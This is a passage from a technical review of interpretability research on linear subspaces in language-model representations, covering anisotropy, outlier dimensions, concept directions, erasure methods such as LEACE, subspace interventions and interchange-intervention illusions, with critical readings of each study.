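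Harder tasks need more coordinates. With the same gte-Qwen2 model, Tsukagoshi and Sasano could cut the vectors to 8 coordinates for classification with little loss. Grouping texts by topic lost about 0.8 points with 128 coordinates, and document search lost about 1.5 with 512. Search has to distinguish each document from all the others, so it depends on details that a sentiment classifier can ignore.

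Even a stable dimension count may not be comparable with counts from other studies. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) estimated the subspace a model uses when it infers a factual relation from examples in its prompt. The estimate stayed between 60 and 70 dimensions when the researchers changed the number of prompt examples and the amount of data used for estimation. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one setting, but it doesn't show that a factual relation is ten times as complex as the English part-of-speech system. Comparing the two would require measuring both in the same layer of the same model, with the same kind of probe and the same tolerated loss of accuracy.

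## Whether the informative directions are those of largest variance

Principal components can be computed without labels, but the first few don't hold most of the information about classes in the example with two axes, and often don't in language models. Much of the variance there comes from how common a word is or from a few extreme values. How much of the class information lies in the directions of largest variance depends on the model, the layer and the set of vectors whose variance the researcher measures.

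### A narrow cone and a few extreme values

In some of the models that Guha measured, the average cosine similarity between static embeddings is well above zero. Such vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy that contextual representations often share. A shared mean is enough to produce it. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common mean m and a deviation of its own with length s, and the deviations are perpendicular to m and to each other. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then

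‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²).

If the mean and the deviations are equally long, every pair of words has a similarity of 0.5, whatever the words mean.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that the mean and the top few principal components of word embeddings encoded word frequency rather than meaning. Removing them improved results on other tasks. Among six recent models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next highest.

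Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, list the training objective, the effects of rare tokens, the geometry of syntax and the attention mechanism as candidates. They also measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position during training, excluding the initial phase. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlation was weak or absent. They argue that anisotropy isn't simply a defect, partly because a linear classifier needs vectors that form separate clusters, and such vectors can't always be spread evenly.

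Principal component analysis subtracts the mean, so a cone that comes only from a shared mean doesn't affect the components, but extreme values do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, the first component accounts for 5% of the variance in the static embeddings, 93% in layers 3 and 4, 64% in the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation, a rescaling step just before the unembedding matrix. In untrained copies of the model, its share stayed around 4–5% throughout.

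Massive activations can give a single direction a share of the variance like 93%. These are values about 1,000 times the average that appear only for particular tokens or positions. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 768 directions, except that one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along a single axis. That axis then has about 93% of the variance, although it only separates those tokens from the rest. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) first divides every coordinate by its standard deviation to keep such coordinates from dominating its subspaces.

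Other extreme values occur for most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer coordinates whose median activation is among the most extreme 1% in that layer. Eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions each had 4 to 38 such outliers. Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outliers to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing randomly chosen coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in every model.

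The outliers mostly promote common words. With only its 36 outlier coordinates left, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was right 4.7% of the time. Without them, it predicted 11,116 different tokens, up from 7,504. Three of the eight models did not fit this pattern. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers, and StableLM-12B lost 19 points but predicted fewer different tokens.

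### Word frequency in the unembedding matrix

A single direction is enough to encode roughly how common each token is. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models by least squares. They looked for the vector d that satisfies

wₜ · d ≈ log pₜ + constant

for every token t, where wₜ is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix and pₜ is its frequency in a large collection of text. With thousands of adjustable numbers, least squares always fits a little. But in untrained matrices the result was hardly better than assuming that all tokens are equally common, while in trained ones it came close to the true frequencies.

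The model's final vector is then λd plus a remainder perpendicular to d. The probability of token t is proportional to pₜ^λ times a factor that depends only on the remainder. At λ = 1, a token that is 100 times as common as another starts with a hundredfold advantage. At λ = 0.5 its advantage is tenfold, and at λ = 0 it has none. Liu, Arora and colleagues found that λ falls as a coherent passage goes on but stays high if they shuffle the tokens. The model relies more on word frequency when the context provides little information. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ became negative, which means that pₜ^λ made common words less likely.

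In every model examined, the top two principal components of the unembedding matrix visibly sort tokens by frequency, with rare words at one end and articles and punctuation at the other. A researcher who kept only those two components to study meaning would therefore mostly be studying frequency.

Frequency also shows up at the bottom of the spectrum. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) computed nearly the same vector, which they call the average token, for a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. They then removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix at a time. These directions are like principal components computed without subtracting the mean, and the tokens' vectors are large along directions with large singular values. The scores of the 100 most common tokens changed most when the removed direction had one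 of the largest or smallest singular values. Removing those directions affected rare or random tokens much less.

They used this to improve text embeddings. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they removed different halves of the 896 dimensions and averaged the scores over 49 datasets.

| Removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Random half of the coordinates | 49.27 |
| Half with the largest singular values | 47.53 |
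| Half with the smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| Middle half | 47.13 |
| Both ends | 54.57 |

Most of the gain comes from removing the directions with the smallest singular values. Removing the half with the largest singular values lowers the score more than removing random coordinates does, so that half contains useful information about meaning, even though the directions with the very largest values also encode word frequency.

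### Concept directions in 17 models

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya and colleagues reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another with a method that rescales the space by the spread of the unembedding vectors. The rescaling worked no better with the model's real eigenvectors than with random ones, beating a plain alignment in 50.3% of cases with the real eigenvectors and 51.0% with the random ones. They then asked where concept directions lie relative to the real eigenvectors.

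They used 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 228 word pairs. Ten are contrasts between verb forms, six are other grammatical contrasts, seven are contrasts of meaning and four are between languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer vectors, which gives a direction v in the space of contextual representations. The reference directions u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of the matrix

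Σ = average over tokens of wₜwₜᵀ,

ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to the diagonal. Apart from the constant and the choice of tokens, these are the singular directions that Wu and colleagues used. The spectral energy of v along uᵢ is the share of v's squared length in that direction:

Eᵢ = (v · uᵢ)² / ‖v‖².

Acharya and colleagues plot the cumulative energy, from the first eigenvector to the last, against the cumulative share of variance. The Gini deviation is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, positive if energy accumulates faster than variance and negative if it accumulates more slowly. Their second measure, the spectral centre of mass, is the share of variance covered when the curve reaches half the total energy.

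The mean Gini deviation was −0.282, and it was negative in all 17 models. But zero is the wrong baseline, because a direction has to lean toward the high-variance axes to score zero. Suppose a plane has 80% of its variance along one axis. A random direction has on average half its energy along each axis, so its curve has reached only 50% when 80% of the variance is covered. Its Gini deviation is −0.15 and its centre of mass is 0.8.

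Random directions have Gini deviations between −0.16 and −0.28 across the 17 models. In 13 of the models, concept directions lean further toward low variance than random directions do. The exceptions are two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The average difference across all 17 models is 0.082, so random directions would produce about 70% of the headline figure.

| Model | Gini deviation, concepts | Centre of mass, concepts | Centre of mass, random |
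|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.396 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.364 | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.359 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.199 | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | −0.076 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Mean of all 17 | −0.282 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

On the second measure, the Llama 3.2 models show almost no gap, and concept directions in OLMoE lean toward high variance more than random directions do. Mistral-7B has a clear gap on this measure but not on the first. The effect is strong in Qwen, SmolLM2 and the smaller Gemma model, but it isn't a general property of language models.

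Adding 15 more categories of meaning, such as synonyms, antonyms and animals with their young, left the average unchanged. Subtracting paired vectors could itself produce the effect by cancelling high-variance components that both words share, so Acharya and colleagues also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, which involve no subtraction. These had Gini deviations of −0.19 to −0.28 in three models. The reported statistical significance is very high, but it is for a comparison with zero. All these values fall within the range for random directions, so they don't show that concept directions differ from random ones.

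Directions built from the unembedding matrix itself, by contrast, lean toward high variance. Acharya and colleagues averaged the differences between the paired tokens' static vectors and found Gini deviations of +0.05 to +0.10 in the four models they tested. For 1,000 random pairs of tokens, the average was between −0.07 and −0.12. The comparison is imperfect because a concept direction averages many pairs, while each random direction is a single difference, possibly between rare word fragments. But the same shift appears across layers, where the mean Gini deviation of concept directions fell from −0.009 at the embedding layer to −0.17 after the first layer, about what random directions give, and to −0.30 around the middle of the network.

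In some models the lean toward low-variance directions is so extreme that it calls for another explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, half of the energy lies in directions that together have 0.1% of the variance. The 358 directions with the least variance have 1.9% of it, so half of the energy is probably in no more than a few dozen of the 3,584 directions. The model may encode concepts in these few directions, or contextual representations in general may vary a lot there, in which case the difference between *any* two words would lean the same way. Differences between the contextual representations of randomly paired words would therefore be a stricter baseline than random directions.

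General variation would also help explain the results of Wu and colleagues. The concept directions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is in both studies, have a centre of mass of 0.997, deep in the low-variance end, yet removing the low-variance half improved the model's text embeddings. If contextual representations have large components at the low-variance end that mostly reflect common words, those components would dominate both the differences between words and the similarities between texts.

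### Parts of speech, and what steering disrupts

Acharya and colleagues propose that syntax occupies the high-variance directions and pushes meaning into the others. To test the claim about syntax, they projected final-layer vectors for 6,585 English words onto the top tenth of the eigenvectors, the bottom tenth, or a random subspace of the same size. They then trained linear probes on the projections to predict 13 part-of-speech tags.

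| Model | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Random tenth | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% |
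| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% |

Probes on the top tenth of directions are more accurate than probes on the bottom tenth in six of the eight models, but never by more than 5.2 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 409 directions account for 27.5% of the variance and the bottom 409 for 1.8%, yet accuracy differs by only 1.6 points. Both sets give accuracy about 20 points below that of the full-space probe. Part-of-speech information is spread over the whole spectrum, with at most slightly more of it at the top. By comparison, Hernandez and Andreas needed ten directions or fewer to classify 81–93% of words correctly in ELMo and BERT. The models and tags differ, but ten directions learned for the task are evidently more useful for classification than hundreds chosen by variance.

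Both Qwen 2.5 models reverse the pattern, whether the cut-off is 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions. Qwen3-4B follows the usual pattern in English, but on Chinese text its bottom tenth of directions is also the more informative. So which directions are informative depends on the language as well as the model.

The steering test compares how much different parts of a concept direction disrupt the model. Acharya and colleagues split each direction into its components in the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth of the spectrum. They added one component at a time to the model's vectors at four layers and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity rises as next-token predictions get worse. In Gemma-2-2B, at a strength of 20, the top component raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom one by 1.8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, at a strength of 1, the increases were 4.6% and 2.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B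 they were 383% and 223%, so either component badly damaged the model.

Two models did not fit the pattern in the paper's first version. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two components did about equal damage at a strength of 10, but the bottom one did far more at 20. Mistral-7B showed no significant difference, with perplexity rising more than a hundredfold for both components. The researchers had also chosen which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results. A revised version includes only strengths at which the output remains interpretable. It reports the predicted asymmetry in four of five models, no significant reversal, and an undetermined result for Mistral.

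We would expect some asymmetry even if the top directions had nothing to do with syntax. Adding a vector v to the final vector, just before the unembedding matrix, changes the tokens' scores by a mean square of vᵀΣv, which equals the eigenvalue when v is a unit eigenvector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared change from a random push within the top tenth of directions is therefore about 15 times that from a push of equal length within the bottom tenth. Acharya and colleagues steered at earlier layers, and later layers can alter the effect, but their test doesn't separate disruption of grammar from a larger effect on the scores in general.

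### Variance in the contextual representations themselves

Acharya and colleagues call a direction low-variance when the tokens' unembedding vectors differ little along it. Contextual representations may still vary greatly along such a direction. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured the variance of contextual representations directly and compared it with what the model needs to predict the next token.

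In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the directions of largest variance affect the output less than random directions do. Two directions account for 90% of the variance, yet when Quemy removed the variation along both and left the mean in place, the model's predictions on a sample passage did not get worse. Keeping only the top 32 principal components, which account for 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269. Quemy also added perturbations of equal length along different sets of eight directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, in nats, a unit of information. The top principal components moved them by 0.12 nats, random directions by 0.56, and the directions to which the output is most sensitive by 6.0.

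This seems to conflict with Macocco and colleagues' finding that a few outlier coordinates matter a great deal. However, the two studies used different models and different operations. Macocco and colleagues set coordinates to zero, which also deletes their average values, while Quemy kept the averages. This matters because a large constant value can favour common words on every input without adding any variance.

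GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of Pythia-70M and several Qwen models, the variance is spread over many directions, and choosing 32 directions by variance worked about as well as choosing them by their effect on the scores. Halfway through the network, the Qwen models do concentrate their variance in a single direction. So does Pythia-160M, where the first component accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle layers. Quemy concludes that Pythia models never do this, but he tested only the 70M model.

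All six of Quemy's models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, regardless of where the variance lay. Rare words account for most of this. In GPT-2, eight coordinates were enough for 34% of tokens, while 39% needed more than 128. The full set of next-token probabilities depends on hundreds of dimensions, but a single property can need very few. For example, the model's uncertainty could be roughly estimated from about six coordinates.

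High-variance coordinates can also be the informative ones, particularly after training on a single task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) classified texts from one coordinate at a time and found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the coordinate's variance. In BERT, on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 0.56% lower with the fifth-largest outlier alone than with the full vector, and 22% lower with the largest outlier alone. A strong correlation is to be expected if training has pushed the classes far apart, since the gap between them then contributes much of the variance. In a general-purpose model, most of the variance has other sources, but the leading components may still reflect a text's broad topic, as Saglam and colleagues suggest, with finer distinctions in lower-variance components.

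Paris and Finn compared the two ways of choosing directions on the same vectors. They took representations from five trained language models and an untrained GPT-2, at five depths each, and used them to predict brain recordings of people listening to a podcast, watching a film or hearing stories. Reduced-rank regression recovered the full linear performance with 1–3% of the dimensions (about 20 in the podcast data), whereas principal component analysis generally needed hundreds.

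Reduced-rank regression uses the brain recordings to choose its directions, so it was bound to need fewer than principal component analysis. The size of the difference also depends on the strict criterion that prediction reach 99% of its maximum across both poorly and well predicted recording sites. Needing hundreds of principal components does not mean that the useful directions have low variance, since a single useful direction that mixes the first 300 components equally would count as one dimension for the regression and 300 for principal component analysis. The comparison does show that the top 20 principal components are a poor substitute for the 20 useful directions.

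Principal components also depend on the text used to compute them. When Paris and Finn computed them from one dataset's words and applied them to another's, the components predicted brain activity significantly worse than those computed from the second dataset. The directions found by regression also lost accuracy when transferred, and tended to lose more for the pairs of datasets where principal components lost more, with a correlation of 0.58. They still predicted brain activity more efficiently than the transferred principal components for every pair.

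## What removing or replacing a subspace shows

When a probe finds information in a subspace, other directions may contain the same information, and the model may not use any of it. To find out, researchers remove the subspace or replace its contents. They can then train a new probe on the altered vectors to see whether the information is still there, or run the rest of the model on them to see whether the output depended on what they changed. The two tests often give different results.

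### Three ways to erase a property

Erasure algorithms change labelled vectors so that linear probes can no longer predict the labels. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced one such algorithm, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out* (2020).

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property and take its weight vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than guessing.

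One round of removal often isn't enough, because the direction a probe uses can differ from the direction along which the classes differ. In the earlier example, truth moves a vector along (1, 0), and topic moves it much further along (0.6, 0.8). A good probe has weights close to (0.8, −0.6), which cancel the effect of topic. After removing that direction, only the component along (0.6, 0.8) is left, and true and false statements still differ there by 60% of the original gap. Variation in topic hides most of this difference, but a second probe would do slightly better than chance. Removing its direction too would erase both truth and topic. In a larger space, the method can likewise remove more directions than necessary, along with other information they carry, and it guarantees only that the last probe failed.

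Linear adversarial concept erasure, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022, fixes the number of directions k in advance. It is the contest between an eraser and a probe mentioned at the start. Both work on the same quantity,

Σ loss(yᵢ, w · Pxᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of vector xᵢ and P is a projection that removes k directions. The probe chooses w to make the loss small, and the eraser chooses P to make it large. Gradient descent can't search directly among projections, because their eigenvalues must be exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm therefore allows eigenvalues in between while it alternates between the two players, and rounds the result to a true projection at the end. If the eraser finds the best possible P, and k is large enough, no linear probe can recover the property. Since the search may stop short of that, researchers still have to train new probes to check.

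Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that an exact formula can replace the contest. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: linear probes can learn nothing about a property exactly when all its classes have the same mean. "Nothing" here means that no linear probe achieves a lower loss than one that ignores the vector and always predicts the overall class frequencies. Of all the linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE makes the one that moves the vectors least, in average squared distance. For two classes it is

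x′ = x − d [w · (x − μ)] / (w · d), with w = Σ⁻¹d,

where d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The vector w points in Fisher's direction. LEACE thus measures the property along Fisher's direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, Fisher's direction ignores the topic, so the edit leaves the topic intact while the gap between true and false statements disappears.

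The C − 1 bound from Fisher's method also applies here, so removing C − 1 directions is always enough to erase a property with C classes. For a two-class property, that is one direction, so erasing the property by removing one direction is not evidence of compression.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means, and the class means may differ again on other text. It also covers only linear probes. Suppose that members of one class have the value 0 in some coordinate, while members of the other have −1 or +1 equally often. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing and a logistic regression learns nothing, but a probe that squares the value classifies every example correctly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use what is left.

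### Frozen and retrained probes

After removing a subspace, a researcher can test a probe that was trained before the removal and left unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on subspaces that supposedly encode the language of a prompt. Other researchers had claimed that suppressing such subspaces makes models better at mathematics in languages other than English.

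Punglia and colleagues took 7,500 competition problems, each in eleven languages, and recorded the contextual representation at the last token of each prompt. They built one subspace by averaging the vectors for each language and finding the directions along which the eleven averages differ, which gives at most ten dimensions. They built a second kind of subspace by subtracting from each vector the average over all translations of the same problem, scaling the result to length one and computing principal components. This can give more than ten dimensions.

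They then tested the subspaces on 250 grade-school problems in the same languages. Before they removed any dimensions, a logistic regression probe identified the language of new problems with 100% accuracy. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after they removed ten dimensions at one middle layer. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of a retrained probe in any setting, including removing up to 100 dimensions.

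| Model | Frozen: language-mean subspace removed | Frozen: principal components removed | Frozen: random subspace removed | Retrained: lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.93% |

In three of the four models, the frozen probe failed on most problems after the subspaces were removed, but a new probe was almost perfect. The old probe relied on the removed directions, but other directions carried the same information, so the subspaces are not necessary in the sense used here. The frozen probe's failure also doesn't show that the removed directions were specifically about language, because removing principal components computed without language labels did about as much damage.

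The result can be reconciled with the theorem behind LEACE, by which ten directions should be enough for eleven languages. Removing the full ten-dimensional subspace makes the eleven language means identical on the competition problems, so a linear probe could not learn to tell the languages apart there. But the probes were trained and tested on the grade-school problems, where the means evidently still differed in other directions. The subspace thus describes how the languages differ on the competition problems and only partly carries over to the grade-school problems. Consistent with this, in the middle layers where the subspace captured least, it held only 24–45% of the squared length of the difference between two translations of a grade-school problem.

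*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) shows how misleading a frozen classifier can be. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji masked the offensive words in toxic comments, subtracted each masked comment's BERT sentence vector from the original comment's, and selected seven principal components of the differences as the toxic subspace. A linear classifier flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments from one news-comment platform before this subspace was removed, and none afterward. Removing a subspace found on these comments also reduced the number of flagged comments from Wikipedia discussions from 867 to 1.

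But the classifier also stopped flagging harmless comments, so its accuracy was 50%. The average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the removal was about 0.8, so the seven directions held roughly 36% of the vectors' squared length. Seven random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would hold 0.9%. A change that large could push every comment below the classifier's old threshold, even if toxic and harmless comments remained as easy to tell apart as before. Retraining the classifier on the changed vectors would show whether they did, but Wang and colleagues report results only for the frozen classifier. They also chose not to generate text, because they couldn't have told whether the removal or the decoding step had made it less toxic.

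### Removal that changes what a model writes

*Projecting Out the Malice* does test generated text. The method starts with 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

1. In each layer, compute the difference between the feed-forward block's outputs for the two sentences in each pair, and find the principal components of these differences.
2. Multiply each component by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and keep the components that promote the most words from a list of offensive words.
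3. Combine the kept components from all layers with another principal component analysis. This gives a subspace of 5 to 14 dimensions, depending on the model.
4. Multiply the output weights of the feed-forward blocks, from a chosen layer onward, by I − P, so that these blocks can no longer write into the subspace.

The researchers then had six models continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of the first ten tokens of each continuation from 0 to 1. Removing the subspace lowered average toxicity by 38–54% on one set of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.43 to 0.25 on that set and from 0.64 to 0.16 on another. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the scores at 0.41 and 0.64.

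Projecting out the subspace reduced toxicity much more than switching off individual neurons. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. When the researchers switched off the 500 most toxic of these vectors, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen model. The remaining vectors can still add up to the same directions, whereas the projection removes those directions from any combination of vectors.

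The edit reduced some of Llama's general ability, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.7 to 11.2. Removing the random subspace raised it further, to 12.6. This is surprising because seven random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.17% of a vector's squared length on average, and Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing a few random coordinates hardly affected predictions. Until someone explains this result, the random control is weaker evidence than it appears.

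The subspace may also encode offensive vocabulary more than hostility, since the researchers selected its directions using a list of offensive words. In one of their examples, the edited Qwen3-14B wrote "posterior" where the original model had used a vulgar word. In another, the edited model continued a prompt about a sexual assault with a man trying to kiss a frightened woman, and the score dropped from 0.99 to 0.17 although the subject had barely changed.

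Removing a few directions can change what a model writes, even though removing ten or even a hundred can leave a property fully decodable, because the layers after the edit act like a frozen probe. Their weights were set during training, so if they read a property from certain directions and those directions are removed, they can't switch to another copy of the information as a retrained probe can. A new probe could therefore still detect toxicity in the edited models, and probably would, because the embeddings and attention blocks can still write into the subspace.

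A change in output doesn't prove that the model was using the specific property a subspace encodes. Later layers may respond strongly to a direction whatever it encodes, which was also the problem with the steering test by Acharya and colleagues. Removing a subspace can also damage the model's computation in general. Showing that the output changed because the model lost a particular property requires comparisons with other directions that have a similar overall effect.

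Punglia and colleagues observed both results with the same language subspaces. They edited Qwen2.5-7B while it read mathematics problems, weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it in the upper ones. Of the 37 versions of this edit they tried, the one with the most correct answers raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The edit therefore affected how the model chose a language, even though probes could still read the language after complete removal of the subspace.

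The apparent gain in reasoning may come from answering in an easier language. When Punglia and colleagues left the model unchanged and added English worked examples to the prompt, accuracy rose by 1.8 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points. Only three of the 37 edits increased the number of answers that were both correct and in the right language. The best of these weakened a single direction and gained 1.6 points, but the researchers chose it using the same problems they used to measure the gain.

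### Replacing the contents of a subspace

Removing a subspace sets part of a vector to zero, a value the model may never encounter in normal use. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed, instead replaces that part with the same part of a vector computed from a different input. To find where a model represents the country in "What is the capital of Spain?", a researcher could replace part of the vector with the corresponding part from "What is the capital of France?" and check whether the answer changes from Madrid to Paris.

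1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and start with any k-dimensional subspace, with projection P.
2. Run the model on the question about Spain and on the same question about France, and record both vectors, h_Spain and h_France.
3. Continue the first run from the mixed vector (I − P)h_Spain + P h_France.
4. Compare the output with what it should be if only the country had changed, which is "Paris". Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make that answer more likely, without changing the model's weights.
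5. Repeat with many pairs of questions, then test the subspace on pairs that weren't used to find it.

If the swap works on new pairs, the subspace is sufficient to control this part of the model's behaviour. This differs from being sufficient for a probe, because the swap works only if the model's later layers use the replaced values.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used this method to study questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" They tested eight models on questions the models had answered correctly without the negation. In 37–71% of cases, the models still gave the same answer, such as "Madrid" for the question above. To find out why, they learned two kinds of subspace in Gemma 3 12B, at the last token of the prompt. Replacing the contents of the first kind changes the category of the answer, for example from a city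 to a sport, while replacing the contents of the second changes which member of the category the model prefers.

They learned both kinds of subspace from questions without negation, kept them fixed, and then measured how negation changes the vectors. The contents of the category subspace stayed largely the same, while those of the preference subspace changed. Within a category, the change had a similar direction whatever the original answer was, and it favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions. The model therefore seems to shift towards that answer largely regardless of which answer it has to exclude. Consistent with this, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also the one they gave most often to negated questions.

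Analysis of individual components agrees with this account. Some attention heads attend less to the word "Spain" under negation, and some feed-forward neurons promote particular cities. Restoring the most influential heads and neurons to their values without negation shifted the answer more than restoring equal numbers of random ones. The corresponding baseline for a subspace is a random subspace of the same dimension. This baseline matters because gradient descent optimizes only for the requested change in output, so in a space of thousands of dimensions it may find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

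### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Take a model that receives a number x, turns it into the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

2 × (second entry) + 1 × (third entry).

The output always equals x and comes from the third entry. The first entry also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

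Suppose we replace the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't involve the third entry. If the original input is 4 and the other is 10, the hidden vector changes from (4, 0, 4) to (7, 3, 4). The output is then 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, the same as if x had changed to 10. The ignored first entry supplied the information and the dormant second entry carried it to the output, although replacing either entry alone does nothing. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this result that the model represents x along (1, 1, 0).

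Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, on a task in which the model must identify which of two people received something. They split the direction into a part that doesn't affect the block's output and a part that does. When they replaced only the second part, most of the effect disappeared. They also found a direction for the same task that passed their tests. It was in another part of the model, where earlier work had already located the information. They conclude that subspace replacement can be informative but needs support from other evidence about how the model works.

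Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, argued in a 2024 reply that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also rules out explanations most people would accept. For example, a model might add two quantities that cancel on every test input. Their sum never varies, so it looks dormant, but changing one quantity and measuring the effect on the sum would still be a good experiment. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

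The two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how often the problem occurs and what counts as a failure. The toy model shows that a successful swap alone doesn't establish that the model normally uses the subspace. Values along the subspace can vary on ordinary inputs, as they do along (1, 1, 0), even when the swap affects the output through a dormant entry.

This objection applies less to differences that the model itself produces, because they don't come from a search for whatever changes the output. In the toy model, changing x from 4 to 10 adds (6, 0, 6) to the hidden vector and leaves the dormant entry at zero. Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference between vectors with and without negation, then subtracted that average from the vectors of negated questions. At the most effective layer, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. An average difference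 may still fit an individual question badly.

### One direction or several

Researchers have also used interventions to count the directions that control a behaviour. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models whether simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements were true, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. They looked for a cone of directions, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors v₁, …, v_k together with all their combinations

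λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with no λ below zero.

Every direction in each cone should control the model's answer. The researchers used gradient descent to search for vectors that turn "No" into "Yes" when added on false statements, turn "Yes" into "No" when removed on true ones, and have little effect on unrelated instructions. They then sampled 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing one made a correct answer wrong.

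| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, nearly every direction sampled from a five-dimensional cone worked. The smallest models had no reliable cone beyond one or two dimensions. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully capture how the larger models represent truth.

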